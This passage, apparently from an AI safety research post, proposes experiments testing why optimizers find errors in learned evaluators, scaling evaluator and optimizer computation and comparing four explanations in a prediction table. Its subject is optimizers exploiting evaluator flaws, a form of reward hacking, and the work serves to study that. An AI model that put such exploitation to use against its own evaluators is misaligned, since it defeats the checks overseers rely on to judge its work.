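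The researchers would give the evaluator 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 units of computation, without any new labels or examples of a better judge's reasoning. They would do the same for the optimizer, and train a new optimizer against each evaluator so that it could adapt. If asymmetry is the cause, the evaluator's error should depend mainly on the ratio between the two amounts. If an optimizer with 1 unit still finds large errors in an evaluator with 1,000, as the Go results suggest it might, the ratio can't be the main explanation.

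Further runs would change the data or the evaluator's method. The four explanations from the debate over image classifiers predict different changes in the gap between the chosen option's score and its true value, averaged over many versions of the task:

| Explanation | More evaluator computation | More data | Better method |
|---|---|---|---|
| No robust evaluator exists | Persists | Persists | Persists |
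| Too little data | Persists | Shrinks | Persists |
| Intractable computation | Shrinks, perhaps at enormous cost | May shrink | Persists |
| Missing algorithm | May shrink slowly | May shrink slowly | Shrinks |

More data may help even when computation is the obstacle, as in the logic-puzzle task of Blanc and colleagues, so the second column alone isn't enough to determine whether computation explains a failure. Calculating s(a) helps because the approximation error would be zero for an evaluator that made full use of its data, even if it had very little.

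Distinguishing an intractable problem from a missing algorithm would be harder. As far as anyone knows, factoring is intractable, so a task built from it could show what results to expect from an intractable problem. For other tasks, finding a better method would show that an algorithm had been missing, but failing to find one would not show that the problem was intractable.
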